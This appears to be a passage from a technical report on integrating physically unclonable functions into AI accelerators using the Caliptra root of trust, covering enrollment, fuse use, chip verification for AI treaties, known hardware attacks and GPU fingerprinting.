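An accelerator company that has chosen a PUF must still connect it to the rest of the chip's security hardware. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, is a useful example because its specifications are public. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, maintains the code. Version 1.0 dates from March 2024 (CHIPS Alliance, 2024) and version 2.1 from October 2025.

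### Caliptra's device secret

A Caliptra chip's identity starts from its unique device secret (UDS). Under version 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the chip's fuses hold an encrypted 512-bit seed for this secret. Each time the chip powers up, it decrypts the seed with a 256-bit key called the obfuscation key. Caliptra derives a private identity key from the device secret and then clears the secret. Software cannot read the device secret or the identity key.

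The identity key signs a certificate for a second key, which signs one for a third, and so on up to the key the running firmware uses. Caliptra mixes a hash of the firmware into the later keys, so a chip that loads different firmware gets different keys.

The seed can come from Caliptra's own random number generator, a machine outside Caliptra, or a combination of the two. If Caliptra generates the seed, nobody has to encrypt it before burning it into the fuses, because decrypting a random number yields another random number, which the chip uses as its device secret.

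Engineers can wire the obfuscation key into the design just before tape-out, but then every chip of that model has the same key. Anyone who extracts it from one chip can decrypt the seed of any other chip whose fuses they can read. CHIPS Alliance expects a secret built into the design to lose all its value over a number of quarters. The specification's preferred alternative, given in a footnote, is a key from a PUF in each chip.

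### What the surrounding chip supplies

Caliptra is a digital design delivered as code, so the company using it has to supply the parts that depend on the manufacturing process. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) covers this work for version 2.1. The surrounding chip provides the SRAM, the read-only memory, the fuses and a source of electrical noise for the random number generator. It also provides a 333 to 400 megahertz clock, a signal that the power is stable, and the obfuscation key, which enters on 256 wires. CHIPS Alliance does not expect companies to change Caliptra's internals, so a PUF has to sit outside Caliptra and connect through these inputs.

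### Device secret or encryption key

In *From Specification to Silicon*, an August 2026 Design & Reuse article, eMemory proposes two uses for PUFrt in a Caliptra chip. The PUF's output can serve directly as the device secret, or it can be used to encrypt the antifuse memory that holds the chip's secrets.

The Caliptra rules leave little room for using a PUF as the device secret. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* for version 2.0 requires the seed to come directly from one-time programmable fuses. In version 2.1, the startup code still takes an encrypted 512-bit seed from a fuse register, according to CHIPS Alliance. eMemory could argue that its PUF qualifies because its bits are broken oxides, much like those in an antifuse memory, but that argument doesn't apply to an SRAM PUF. The integrator shows compliance with a written statement of conformance, so whether a PUF qualifies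 may depend on how strictly people read "fuses".

A company can also use a PUF to generate the random number that the factory burns into fuses as the seed. The specification allows this, but the PUF has no further role once the seed is burned.

eMemory says that using its PUF as the device secret saves money by avoiding key injection and the associated hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines for holding keys. The saving is probably smaller than that suggests. Caliptra can already generate its own seed without injection, and the manufacturer still needs a hardware security module to sign each chip's certificate.

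eMemory's warning about shared obfuscation keys, on the other hand, agrees with CHIPS Alliance's own view, and a PUF that supplies the obfuscation key fits the specification. An attacker who reads the fuses then has only an encrypted seed. The seed also makes a biased PUF less dangerous, because guessing the PUF's key is useless to anyone who cannot read the fuses.

This arrangement still requires the obfuscation key to be reconstructed exactly. If one bit is wrong, decryption produces a completely different device secret without reporting an error, and the chip's identity no longer matches its certificate. The PUF controller should therefore check the reconstructed key before passing it on.

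Synopsys sells a similar combination, which it describes in *Building Trust At The Silicon Level*, a sponsored article in Semiconductor Engineering. The product uses a key from an SRAM PUF to encrypt the contents of an antifuse memory with AES-256. Synopsys lists AI accelerators among the intended uses and says the product is available on unnamed advanced nodes, with more to be added according to demand. An SRAM PUF is normally available early on a new node, but this product can't be offered there until the antifuse memory is also available.

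Encryption with a per-chip key improves on some existing designs. According to Google, the fuse controller in OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, scrambles secret data with a constant that is the same in every chip. eMemory traces Caliptra's fuse interface to OpenTitan.

### Placement, power and boot order

The PUF should be on the same die as Caliptra because CHIPS Alliance requires the obfuscation key to travel only over hardware wires and to be invisible everywhere else. Designers must also keep the registers that hold the key off the scan chain, a test circuit that lets factory equipment read a chip's internal state.

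An SRAM PUF cannot use Caliptra's memories, because the chip must zero them at every power-up before Caliptra starts, which would erase the start-up values the PUF reads. The PUF needs a separate SRAM block. If the chip replaces faulty rows in that block with spares, it must do so before enrollment, because a later repair would change which cells the PUF reads.

CHIPS Alliance forbids switching off Caliptra independently of the rest of the chip, so a PUF memory with its own power switch has to be in a different power domain from Caliptra. Caliptra reads the obfuscation key only once per power-up. After a warm reset, which leaves the power on, it keeps the keys it has already derived. The PUF memory can therefore stay off while the accelerator runs, which nearly stops its aging, and nothing has to store the root key while the memory is off.

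A cold start with an SRAM PUF would go like this:

1. The chip powers up the PUF memory, and the PUF controller reads the start-up values.
2. The controller fetches the helper data, reconstructs the root key, checks it and derives the obfuscation key. The chip then switches off the PUF memory.
3. The chip zeroes Caliptra's memories and starts its clock. At least 10 clock cycles later, it signals that the power is stable.
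4. After at least 10 more cycles, the chip releases Caliptra from reset, and Caliptra captures the obfuscation key.
5. Caliptra reads the seed from the fuses, decrypts it and derives the identity key. It clears the obfuscation key and the device secret.
6. Caliptra checks and loads its firmware, then helps start the rest of the chip.

If reconstruction fails in step 2, the controller should cut power to the PUF memory and try again before the chip continues to the next step, because once Caliptra has captured a wrong key, only another power cycle can replace it.

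Step 2 is harder if the helper data is stored outside the chip. The version 2.1 specification has an option for Caliptra to receive PUF data from flash memory or from the server's management controller before it derives its keys. CHIPS Alliance is still reviewing the security of this option and may remove it. The option is also hard to reconcile with the version 2.0 rule that the obfuscation key must be ready before Caliptra leaves reset, because Caliptra's startup code must be running to receive the data. Designers can avoid the problem by storing the helper data in fuses or by giving the PUF controller its own connection to the flash.

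### Enrollment on the production line

Factories test chips at wafer sort, while the dies are still part of the wafer, and again at final test, after packaging. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* organizes the work around lifecycle states, which the chip records in fuses and can only move through in one direction. The guide recommends roughly this sequence:

1. The tester unlocks a blank chip, tests it and burns in the tokens, or passwords, that later state changes require.
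2. It moves the chip to the manufacturing state, then burns in the seed and the hashes of the public keys that will check the chip's firmware.
3. Caliptra derives the identity key and issues a certificate request with an authentication code.
4. A hardware security module checks the code and signs the certificate.
5. The tester moves the chip to the production state, which closes the debug connections that were open during manufacturing.

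The guide does not mention PUFs. If a PUF supplies the obfuscation key, the factory must enroll the PUF before step 3, because a different obfuscation key would give the chip a different identity. The authentication code in step 3 comes from a key that all chips of the design share, so it ties the request to the design but not to a particular chip. A PUF does not change this, and the manufacturer must still ensure that each certificate goes to a real chip.

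Enrolling at wafer sort would reveal a faulty PUF before the company pays to package the die with expensive memory. But soldering heat and mechanical stress during assembly may change how some cells behave, and the test probes don't supply power exactly as the finished package does. A reasonable compromise is to test the PUF at wafer sort and enroll it at final test. The tester can then repeat the reading at another temperature, count the corrected bits and, if enough error-correction margin remains, block further enrollment.

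### Chips that fail and chips that come back

Since the Caliptra guide does not cover PUFs, the manufacturer needs its own procedure for chips that fail enrollment. It can start by switching the memory off and reading it again. A self-test can also help find the cause. Microchip's clears and checks the PUF controller's digital logic, so if it passes, the fault is more likely to be in the memory.

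An accelerator is too valuable to throw away over a kilobyte of bad SRAM, so the designer can include a second PUF block. If one block in 1,000 failed, and failures were independent, both blocks would fail in about one chip in a million. The company could use a shared obfuscation key for those chips. The certificate should record this, because their protection would be weaker.

A chip that the manufacturer rejects can enter the scrap state from any other state without a token. The chip then destroys its stored secrets by burning all their bits to 1. This works well if the PUF supplies only the obfuscation key, because the device secret cannot be recovered without the seed. But if an SRAM PUF's output were itself the device secret, anyone with a copy of the helper data could still recover the secret from the scrapped chip, since burning fuses does not change the SRAM's start-up values.

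Engineers also need debug access to analyze faulty accelerators that customers return. Caliptra has a separate state for returned parts, which requires a token to enter and reopens that access. The chip cannot go back to the production state, so the customer needs a replacement with a new identity. Caliptra clears its secrets before opening its debug port, but a PUF controller outside Caliptra needs its own rule to withhold the key. If the fault is in the circuit board instead, and a technician moves the chip to a new board, any helper data in the old board's flash must move too.

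### Why the fuses stay

Synopsys's claim that its PUF eliminates the need for secure memory is fair for keys, but a chip has other things to store. The fields in the reference fuse layout for Caliptra 2.1.1 total 3,432 bytes, and the seed for the device secret takes 64 of them, or less than 2 percent. Replacing the seed with an SRAM PUF that keeps its helper data in fuses would require more fuses, because the helper data takes 330 to 1,248 bytes in the designs worked out earlier.

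Most of the other fuses hold values that someone has to choose, such as hashes of the public keys used to check firmware and debug requests. A PUF cannot provide these values. Other fuses record changes during the chip's life, such as which signing keys the manufacturer has revoked and the oldest firmware version the chip may run.

A chip could encrypt these records with a PUF key and store them in flash, but encryption does not stop an attacker from restoring an old copy. The chip would decrypt it correctly and accept old firmware with a known flaw. A fuse avoids this because nobody can turn a burned bit back into a 0.

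Caliptra also lets an accelerator's owner burn extra randomness into the fuses after buying it. The chip mixes this into its second key, so a thief who copied the device secret in the supply chain cannot derive the new key. The version 2.1 specification provides only two 16-byte fuse slots for this, and a second-hand buyer may find both full.

### Packages with several dies

Large accelerators increasingly combine several dies, sometimes from different suppliers, in one package. In Caliptra 2.1, one die can run the security controller for the whole package, or each die can have its own. If only one die has an identity, it should be a compute die. If a small input-output die held the identity instead, someone with access to the assembly line could pair it with different compute dies, and the package would still present the same identity.

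Basic tracking of a die requires only a "fuzzy" identifier, a noisy response that the chip never corrects, rather than a full key. According to Synopsys, 0.2 kilobytes of SRAM, or about 1,600 cells, is enough for one. With an error rate of 15 percent, two readings of the same die differ in about 240 places, while readings of two different dies differ in about 800. If the cells were independent, treating two readings as the same die when they differ in fewer than 480 places would almost never be wrong. A 256-bit key takes about five times as much memory.

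The factory can use this identifier to follow a die from the earliest stage of production, even if the die has no permanent memory. The identifier works when someone reads the die directly, but it is no better than a serial number over a network. The cells that produce it should not also supply a root key, because the tracking database would contain their values.

For stronger checks, Synopsys suggests either using the PUF to derive secret keys shared by the dies in a package, or giving each die a private key and a certificate from its manufacturer. In August 2026, Arm and PUFsecurity presented a plan of the second kind for packages with dies from several vendors, according to Design & Reuse's *PUFsecurity, subsidiary of eMemory, Advances Hardware-anchored Trust for AI Infrastructure*. Each die would derive its own identity, which would reduce the need for the factory to inject secrets. The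 accelerator company could then sign a list of the dies in each finished package to reveal any later substitution.

### PUFs in data-center chips

None of the specifications, papers or vendor announcements discussed so far mentions a data-center AI accelerator that contains a PUF. Nvidia has published 5-nanometer PUF designs and helped found Caliptra, but its H100 relies on fused keys. A chip with Caliptra may not contain a PUF, because the obfuscation key can be a shared one. Accelerator companies often keep security details confidential, so some may use a PUF without announcing it.

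In an August 2026 announcement, PUFsecurity promotes its technology for AI data centers and cites experience with real chips but names none. It also mentions baseboard management controllers, the small chips that let operators control servers remotely, without naming a model that uses its PUF. Public documentation exists for other kinds of products. For example, Microchip describes how the system controller in its FPGAs extracts two master keys from a licensed SRAM PUF.

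### How long it would take

The time needed to add a PUF depends mostly on whether the company decides to do it before the design freeze, when designers stop adding features so that they can finish the layout and testing. Before the freeze, a soft-IP controller and a block of ordinary SRAM are a small addition to a large project. After it, the PUF usually has to wait for the next version of the chip.

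| Route | What has to happen first | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM PUF, before the design freeze | Measure start-up values on a test chip | Little or none if the company already planned a test chip |
| SRAM PUF, after the design freeze | Start the next version of the chip | Until that version |
| Hard macro on a new node | Vendor redraws, manufactures and qualifies it | About 12 to 18 months from the vendor's tape-out, going by eMemory's record |
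| New material or mask | Foundry develops and requalifies its process | Probably years |

Except for eMemory's dates, these delays are judgments based on the work involved. A company can shorten the wait for a hard macro by committing to it before it is qualified, but then a problem with the macro could delay the whole accelerator. Adding a process step is the least attractive option, because the foundry would have to show that the step does not harm the billions of other transistors on the die.

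*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives rough estimates for a much larger change, which adds a processor that monitors what an accelerator does and an enclosure that protects it from tampering. Adding this hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take an estimated 1 to 4 years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, based on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins work, so a project that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

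A PUF alone should be nearer the bottom of the 1-to-4-year range, since it is a small block that companies can license. The displacement time would be about the same, because it depends on how quickly data centers buy new chips. Petrie and Aarne note that it would lengthen if growth in computing power slowed. Old chips would also still work after they stopped being useful for frontier development. Accelerators with fused keys already have a per-chip secret, though, so a registry could start with those and add chips with PUFs as they arrive.

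A software PUF, such as the one Synopsys sells, would avoid the wait for new chips. On an accelerator, the manufacturer would have to sign new firmware that reads some SRAM before anything clears it, but the chip's permanent startup code may clear it first. Enrollment would also happen in the owner's data center instead of the factory. The chip would have to use its existing fused key to authenticate the new one, so the new identity would be no more trustworthy than the old.

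## What a PUF adds to verifying an AI chip, and how it can fail

Suppose two states have agreed to limit large training runs, and one wants to check an accelerator that the other has declared at a data center. The chip has a PUF that supplies Caliptra's obfuscation key. A remote check would go roughly like this:

1. The chip starts up and reconstructs its root key, which allows Caliptra to recover the chip's identity key.
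2. Caliptra hashes the firmware and derives a signing key that depends on the hash. A chain of certificates links this key to the identity key.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a statement containing that number, the firmware hash and any report on its recent work.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the identity key and finds the matching public key in the treaty's registry, next to the chip's declared location.
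6. The verifier notes how long the reply took, which limits how far away the chip can be.

The PUF takes part only in the first step, so it supports some of the verifier's conclusions and not others:

| Question | What the answer depends on | What the PUF contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip signed? | The identity key and the registry | A secret tied to one die |
| Could someone have read the key with the power off? | How the chip keeps its secret | An SRAM PUF leaves no key in an unpowered chip |
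| Where is the chip? | The reply time | Makes a decoy harder to build |
| Which firmware is it running? | The hash and the certificates | Protects the key behind the certificates |
| Are the firmware and the circuit honest? | Code review and inspection of sample chips | Nothing |
| What did the chip compute? | A trustworthy meter or monitoring processor | Helps to sign the report |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a timed challenge of this kind the best-developed method for verifying location. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the signer at most 1,500 kilometers away. But the signer is whatever device holds the key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the owner could extract it. A small computer could then answer from the declared data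 center while the accelerator runs somewhere else. A PUF helps to verify location only by making the key harder to extract.

A PUF does even less to show what the chip has computed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a secure module can process its input correctly and still give an untrustworthy result if the input was false. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes getting reliable input by adding a second processor that monitors the accelerator, with a tamper-proof enclosure to protect it.

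The check also covers only chips that are in the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which estimates that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Putting PUFs in new chips would not help find them.

### What governance proposals say about PUFs

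Most proposals call for a unique identifier without saying how the chip should protect it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty that requires states to give every advanced AI chip an identifier and report it to an international organization. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes secure tracking for each chip above a performance threshold, and lists altered hardware and faked locations as ways to defeat the tracking.

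Ansari rates chip registries as achievable in the near term. The comment there that PUFs need more research is a single sentence from another author, Arslan. It is a reasonable caution, but not an engineering assessment of any particular PUF.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) discusses PUFs as a way for a chip to prove remotely that nobody has tampered with it, but adds that there is little evidence of tamper-proofing working in practice. This use requires an enclosure PUF, whose key depends on an intact cover. O'Gara and colleagues, including Vincent Immler, who researches such enclosures, state that an SRAM PUF does not protect the rest of the chip against tampering. An owner could alter the circuit that counts an accelerator's operations, and the SRAM PUF would still produce the right key.

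Reuel and colleagues also leave open whether the protected execution environments on current accelerators, areas of the processor that keep code and data private from the rest of the system, can reliably prove a specific chip's identity. A PUF could give such an environment a better-protected key, but the environment would still need independent testing.

Some hardware controls need no secret in the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator. Each block controls an essential function, such as routing data, and stops it when a usage allowance runs out. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, and an outside authorizer signs a license for that number. The block then checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit. An attacker who reads the public key can't use it to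 sign licenses, so there is no secret for a PUF to protect. A chip does need a secret to prove its identity, because it must sign with a private key of its own.

Petrie mentions PUFs only for a backup design that avoids cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature scheme. Each block in that design shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and a license must contain 50 of those bits, chosen at random. Petrie uses antifuses for the secret bits for simplicity. With a PUF, the factory would have to read out every block's response and give it to the authorizer, so the secret would no longer exist only in the chip. The block would also have to tolerate bits that flip.

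### Choosing between a PUF and fuses

A chip can generate its own random secret and burn it into fuses. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) rejects this approach for processors that people could trust without trusting the manufacturer, because an attacker can image the fuses. It recommends a PUF instead, which regenerates the key at each start.

The argument holds for an SRAM PUF compared with an unencrypted secret in fuses, but not for an oxide-breakdown PUF, whose broken oxides are visible under an electron microscope. Bellemare notes that attackers have reconstructed such keys with very high accuracy. In a Caliptra chip, where the fuses hold only an encrypted seed, the PUF's advantage is that each chip gets its own obfuscation key.

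The lack of key injection, which supporters of PUFs also cite, is no advantage over a chip that generates its own fused secret.

The case against a PUF is mostly the extra engineering work. The manufacturer has to measure error rates, enroll each chip and maintain the helper data, and a mistake in any of these could leave an expensive accelerator without its identity. The chip also keeps its fuses with or without a PUF. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya writes that factories already burn an identifier into each die during wafer test, typically recording its production lot, wafer and position. Adding a random secret at the same stage takes little further effort. Defenders of PUFs can reasonably answer objections about silicon cost by arguing that a stronger error-correcting code adds almost nothing to the cost of a chip this large and that the factory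 tests every die anyway, but the engineering work remains.

An unpowered chip with a PUF holds no key, but this protects less against the chip's owner than against a thief. A thief who steals a chip from a warehouse may never see it running in its server. In treaty verification, the suspected cheater is the owner, who can switch the chip on at any time, study it for years, and attack the key while the chip is using it. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warns that commercial chip security is not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

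An SRAM PUF still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to keep a 5- or 3-nanometer chip working while probing it. An owner who wants to hide the chip also needs it to survive the attack, since using its key to give a decoy its identity is pointless if there is no working accelerator left to move.

If each chip has its own secret, whether in a PUF or in fuses, an attacker must also repeat the extraction for every chip. If one extraction took a laboratory two days, to pick a figure for illustration, 10,000 chips would take it 55 years. Ansari likewise considers it implausible that even a state would probe thousands of chips one by one. For a treaty, having a different secret in each chip therefore matters more than whether the secret comes from a PUF.

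### How attackers get around a PUF

An attacker may be able to learn a PUF's response even though the PUF is called "unclonable". Ideally, probing a PUF would disturb it enough to destroy the key, but Bellemare acknowledges attacks that read the response without altering it. An attacker might also measure the transistors of an unpowered chip precisely enough to simulate their start-up values. Bellemare judges this infeasible with current techniques but thinks they may improve.

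In *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), a report from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security similarly warns that attackers can sometimes replicate or approximate widely used PUFs, including SRAM PUFs, by measuring how they behave. His remedy is a "liveness test", in which an AI model checks whether repeated readings show the noise and drift of a real device. The report gives no success rates for the attacks or the test.

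A liveness test could help a buyer who can test a suspicious chip directly, but it does not suit the remote check described above. The test needs the raw, noisy response, which a PUF used for a root key should never release. And an attacker who has learned the root key can make the same signatures in ordinary software, without imitating the noise.

Designers can give an attacker less time to read the PUF's memory or the keys by powering the memory only at startup and clearing the keys right after use. A chip could also destroy its PUF when it detects an intrusion, as the 3-nanometer research design can. This works only if the sensors still have power and detect the intrusion.

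The signing circuit is also vulnerable. Its power consumption and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, so an attacker who measures them over many signatures may be able to work out the key. Bellemare notes that two well-known secure processor designs, Intel's SGX and the academic Sanctum, do not protect their signing keys against this. Sanctum can use a PUF, but hiding the root secret this way does not stop the circuit from leaking the signing key.

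The standard defense splits the key into random shares and computes on each one separately, so measuring one share reveals nothing useful. Repeating the calculation and comparing the results catches errors an attacker induces. Both methods slow the circuit down, which would be a serious problem for AI training but hardly matters for a block that signs a few statements a day.

An attacker can also target the error correction by changing the helper data and watching whether the chip still starts, measuring the decoder's power use, or disturbing the decoder while it runs. A chip's owner has time for attacks that need many attempts, since one restart a minute adds up to more than half a million a year. Signing the helper data does not stop an attacker from measuring the decoder as it processes the genuine data, so the decoder needs the same protection as the signing circuit.

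Machine learning remains the main threat to PUFs that answer challenges. Since Maes's tests on arbiter PUFs, researchers have proposed designs meant to be harder to attack, but Bellemare writes that nobody has yet shown any of them to be secure. A root-key PUF avoids this attack because its responses never leave the chip.

### Enrollment between states that do not trust each other

A company that buys a PUF usually trusts its own factory. A state that relies on chips from a rival's supplier cannot. Even an ideal PUF leaves a dishonest manufacturer several ways to cheat:

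- It could copy the raw response through a test connection during enrollment and use it later to compute the root key.
- It could replace the PUF with a circuit that calculates a different value for each chip by a secret formula. The values would look random and differ in about half their bits, so they would pass the usual measurements.
- It could certify a key that exists only on a server, and let the server answer for a chip that is elsewhere or does not exist.

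In each case the signatures would be valid and the registry would look normal.

If state A's manufacturer holds copies of the keys in state B's accelerators, A could forge a statement that makes B appear to be breaking the treaty. B could also break the treaty and claim that the evidence was forged. A might also have certified decoys in place of its own accelerators. Both states therefore need evidence of how the chips were enrolled, which a signature can't provide.

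Bellemare separates the assumptions behind a trusted processor, each of which the evidence would have to cover. The design must be secure, the factory must follow it, and nobody may learn the root secret during manufacture. The secret must also stay safe afterward, computations must not leak, and nobody must be able to forge the processor's statements. A PUF can help keep the secret safe during and after manufacture, but only if the factory has built the real PUF circuit. Sanctum assumes that the manufacturer might try to read the secret but builds the chip as designed. In a treaty, at least one side would have to allow for a manufacturer that departs from the design.

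The states could check the circuit by publishing its design and comparing manufactured chips with it. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample. If 1 percent of chips were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If 0.1 percent were altered, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. In a production run of a million, those shares would be 10,000 and 1,000 altered chips.

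*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* sets the goal of detecting whether many chips lack the required features, so inspectors do not have to find every bad chip. The right sample size therefore depends on how many altered chips would matter.

The manufacturer must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. Bellemare recommends cut-and-choose, in which the inspectors pick some chips from a finished batch to destroy and examine, and the rest enter service only if those pass. X-ray methods might eventually image a chip without destroying it, but they are at an early stage. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller features and additional layers of metal make it harder for defenders to find a hidden change, as well as for attackers to find the security circuit.

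Even perfect imaging cannot show whether someone copied the response during enrollment, because copying leaves no mark on the silicon. The best protection is to have the chip enroll itself and send out only its public key and helper data, with no test connection to the raw response, so that the factory has no response to copy. Engineers need raw responses to measure error rates, so they would have to take them from separate test chips. Inspectors from both states could watch the enrollment and seal the finished accelerators until installation.

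Caliptra lets the chip's owner add randomness after purchase. This gives some further protection against a copied device secret, but it cannot stop a circuit designed to give false results from doing so.

After a chip passes inspection, Bellemare would record its PUF's public key in a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter unnoticed. Two states could get much the same benefit by each keeping a signed copy of the registry. Both methods would reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the original entry was correct.

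The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the proposal for a monitoring processor and enclosure, does not cover the security of the assembly chain or the inspection of factories. That is a large omission for a treaty. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one hidden change can affect a whole production run. Ansari suggests requiring that tampering leave evidence for inspectors to find, as in nuclear inspections, rather than requiring that it be impossible. An honest PUF would fit within such a system, but most of the assurance would come from the inspections.

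### Fingerprinting GPUs already in use

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to avoid stored keys by using manufacturing differences between unmodified GPUs. Their method behaves like a PUF with many challenges but is software, so it could run on accelerators already in data centers.

A GPU does its calculations in many parallel units called streaming multiprocessors. In each round of the test, one thread from each unit races to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number a thread reads shows its place in the order. This order differs between GPUs, and the numbers recorded over many rounds form a fingerprint.

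A number called a seed determines which threads race and how long each one waits. Before the GPUs are sold, a trusted party records their fingerprints for many secret seeds. To check a GPU later, the verifier sends an unused seed from this set, compares the answer with the record and measures the reply time. Using each seed only once prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every GPU and seed, they recorded the fingerprints from eight runs and compared those from the other two with all the recorded fingerprints for that seed.

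| Method | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One new run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two new runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a further test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

These are good results for an early test, since guessing would be right about 4 percent of the time. But the data cannot rule out an error rate of 1.5 percent, which would mean 1,500 failed checks per 100,000 accelerators. The test also always chose the closest match among the GPUs on record. A real verifier would need a cutoff for rejecting a GPU that is not on record, and the accuracy figures do not show how well a cutoff would work. Tee and Happel say the method still needs tests across temperatures, after power cycles and transport, and over a GPU's lifetime. All of these conditions also affect an SRAM PUF.

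Fingerprinting makes enrollment between rivals easier in one respect, because each state could record runs of its own secret seeds on the same GPUs without relying on the manufacturer to keep a secret. One check a day for five years would take 1,825 seeds, or about 12 hours of testing per GPU at eight recorded runs per seed. Each state would have to guard its records, because anyone who obtained them could answer checks in the GPU's place. A verifier could also use a fingerprint alongside the fused key in an existing accelerator, so that a decoy with a stolen key would need the right fingerprint as well.

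The long running time is a problem for checking location. One percent of 2.9 seconds is 29 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel 4,350 kilometers and back. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster, perhaps by raising the GPU's clock speed, could move the GPU that much farther away without delaying the reply.

The owner can also run the program on any number of seeds and try to build a model that predicts the answers, the approach that defeated arbiter PUFs. Tee and Happel did not test this attack. They call for repeated attempts to break the method and suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and holding some back so that an owner could not prepare for all of them.
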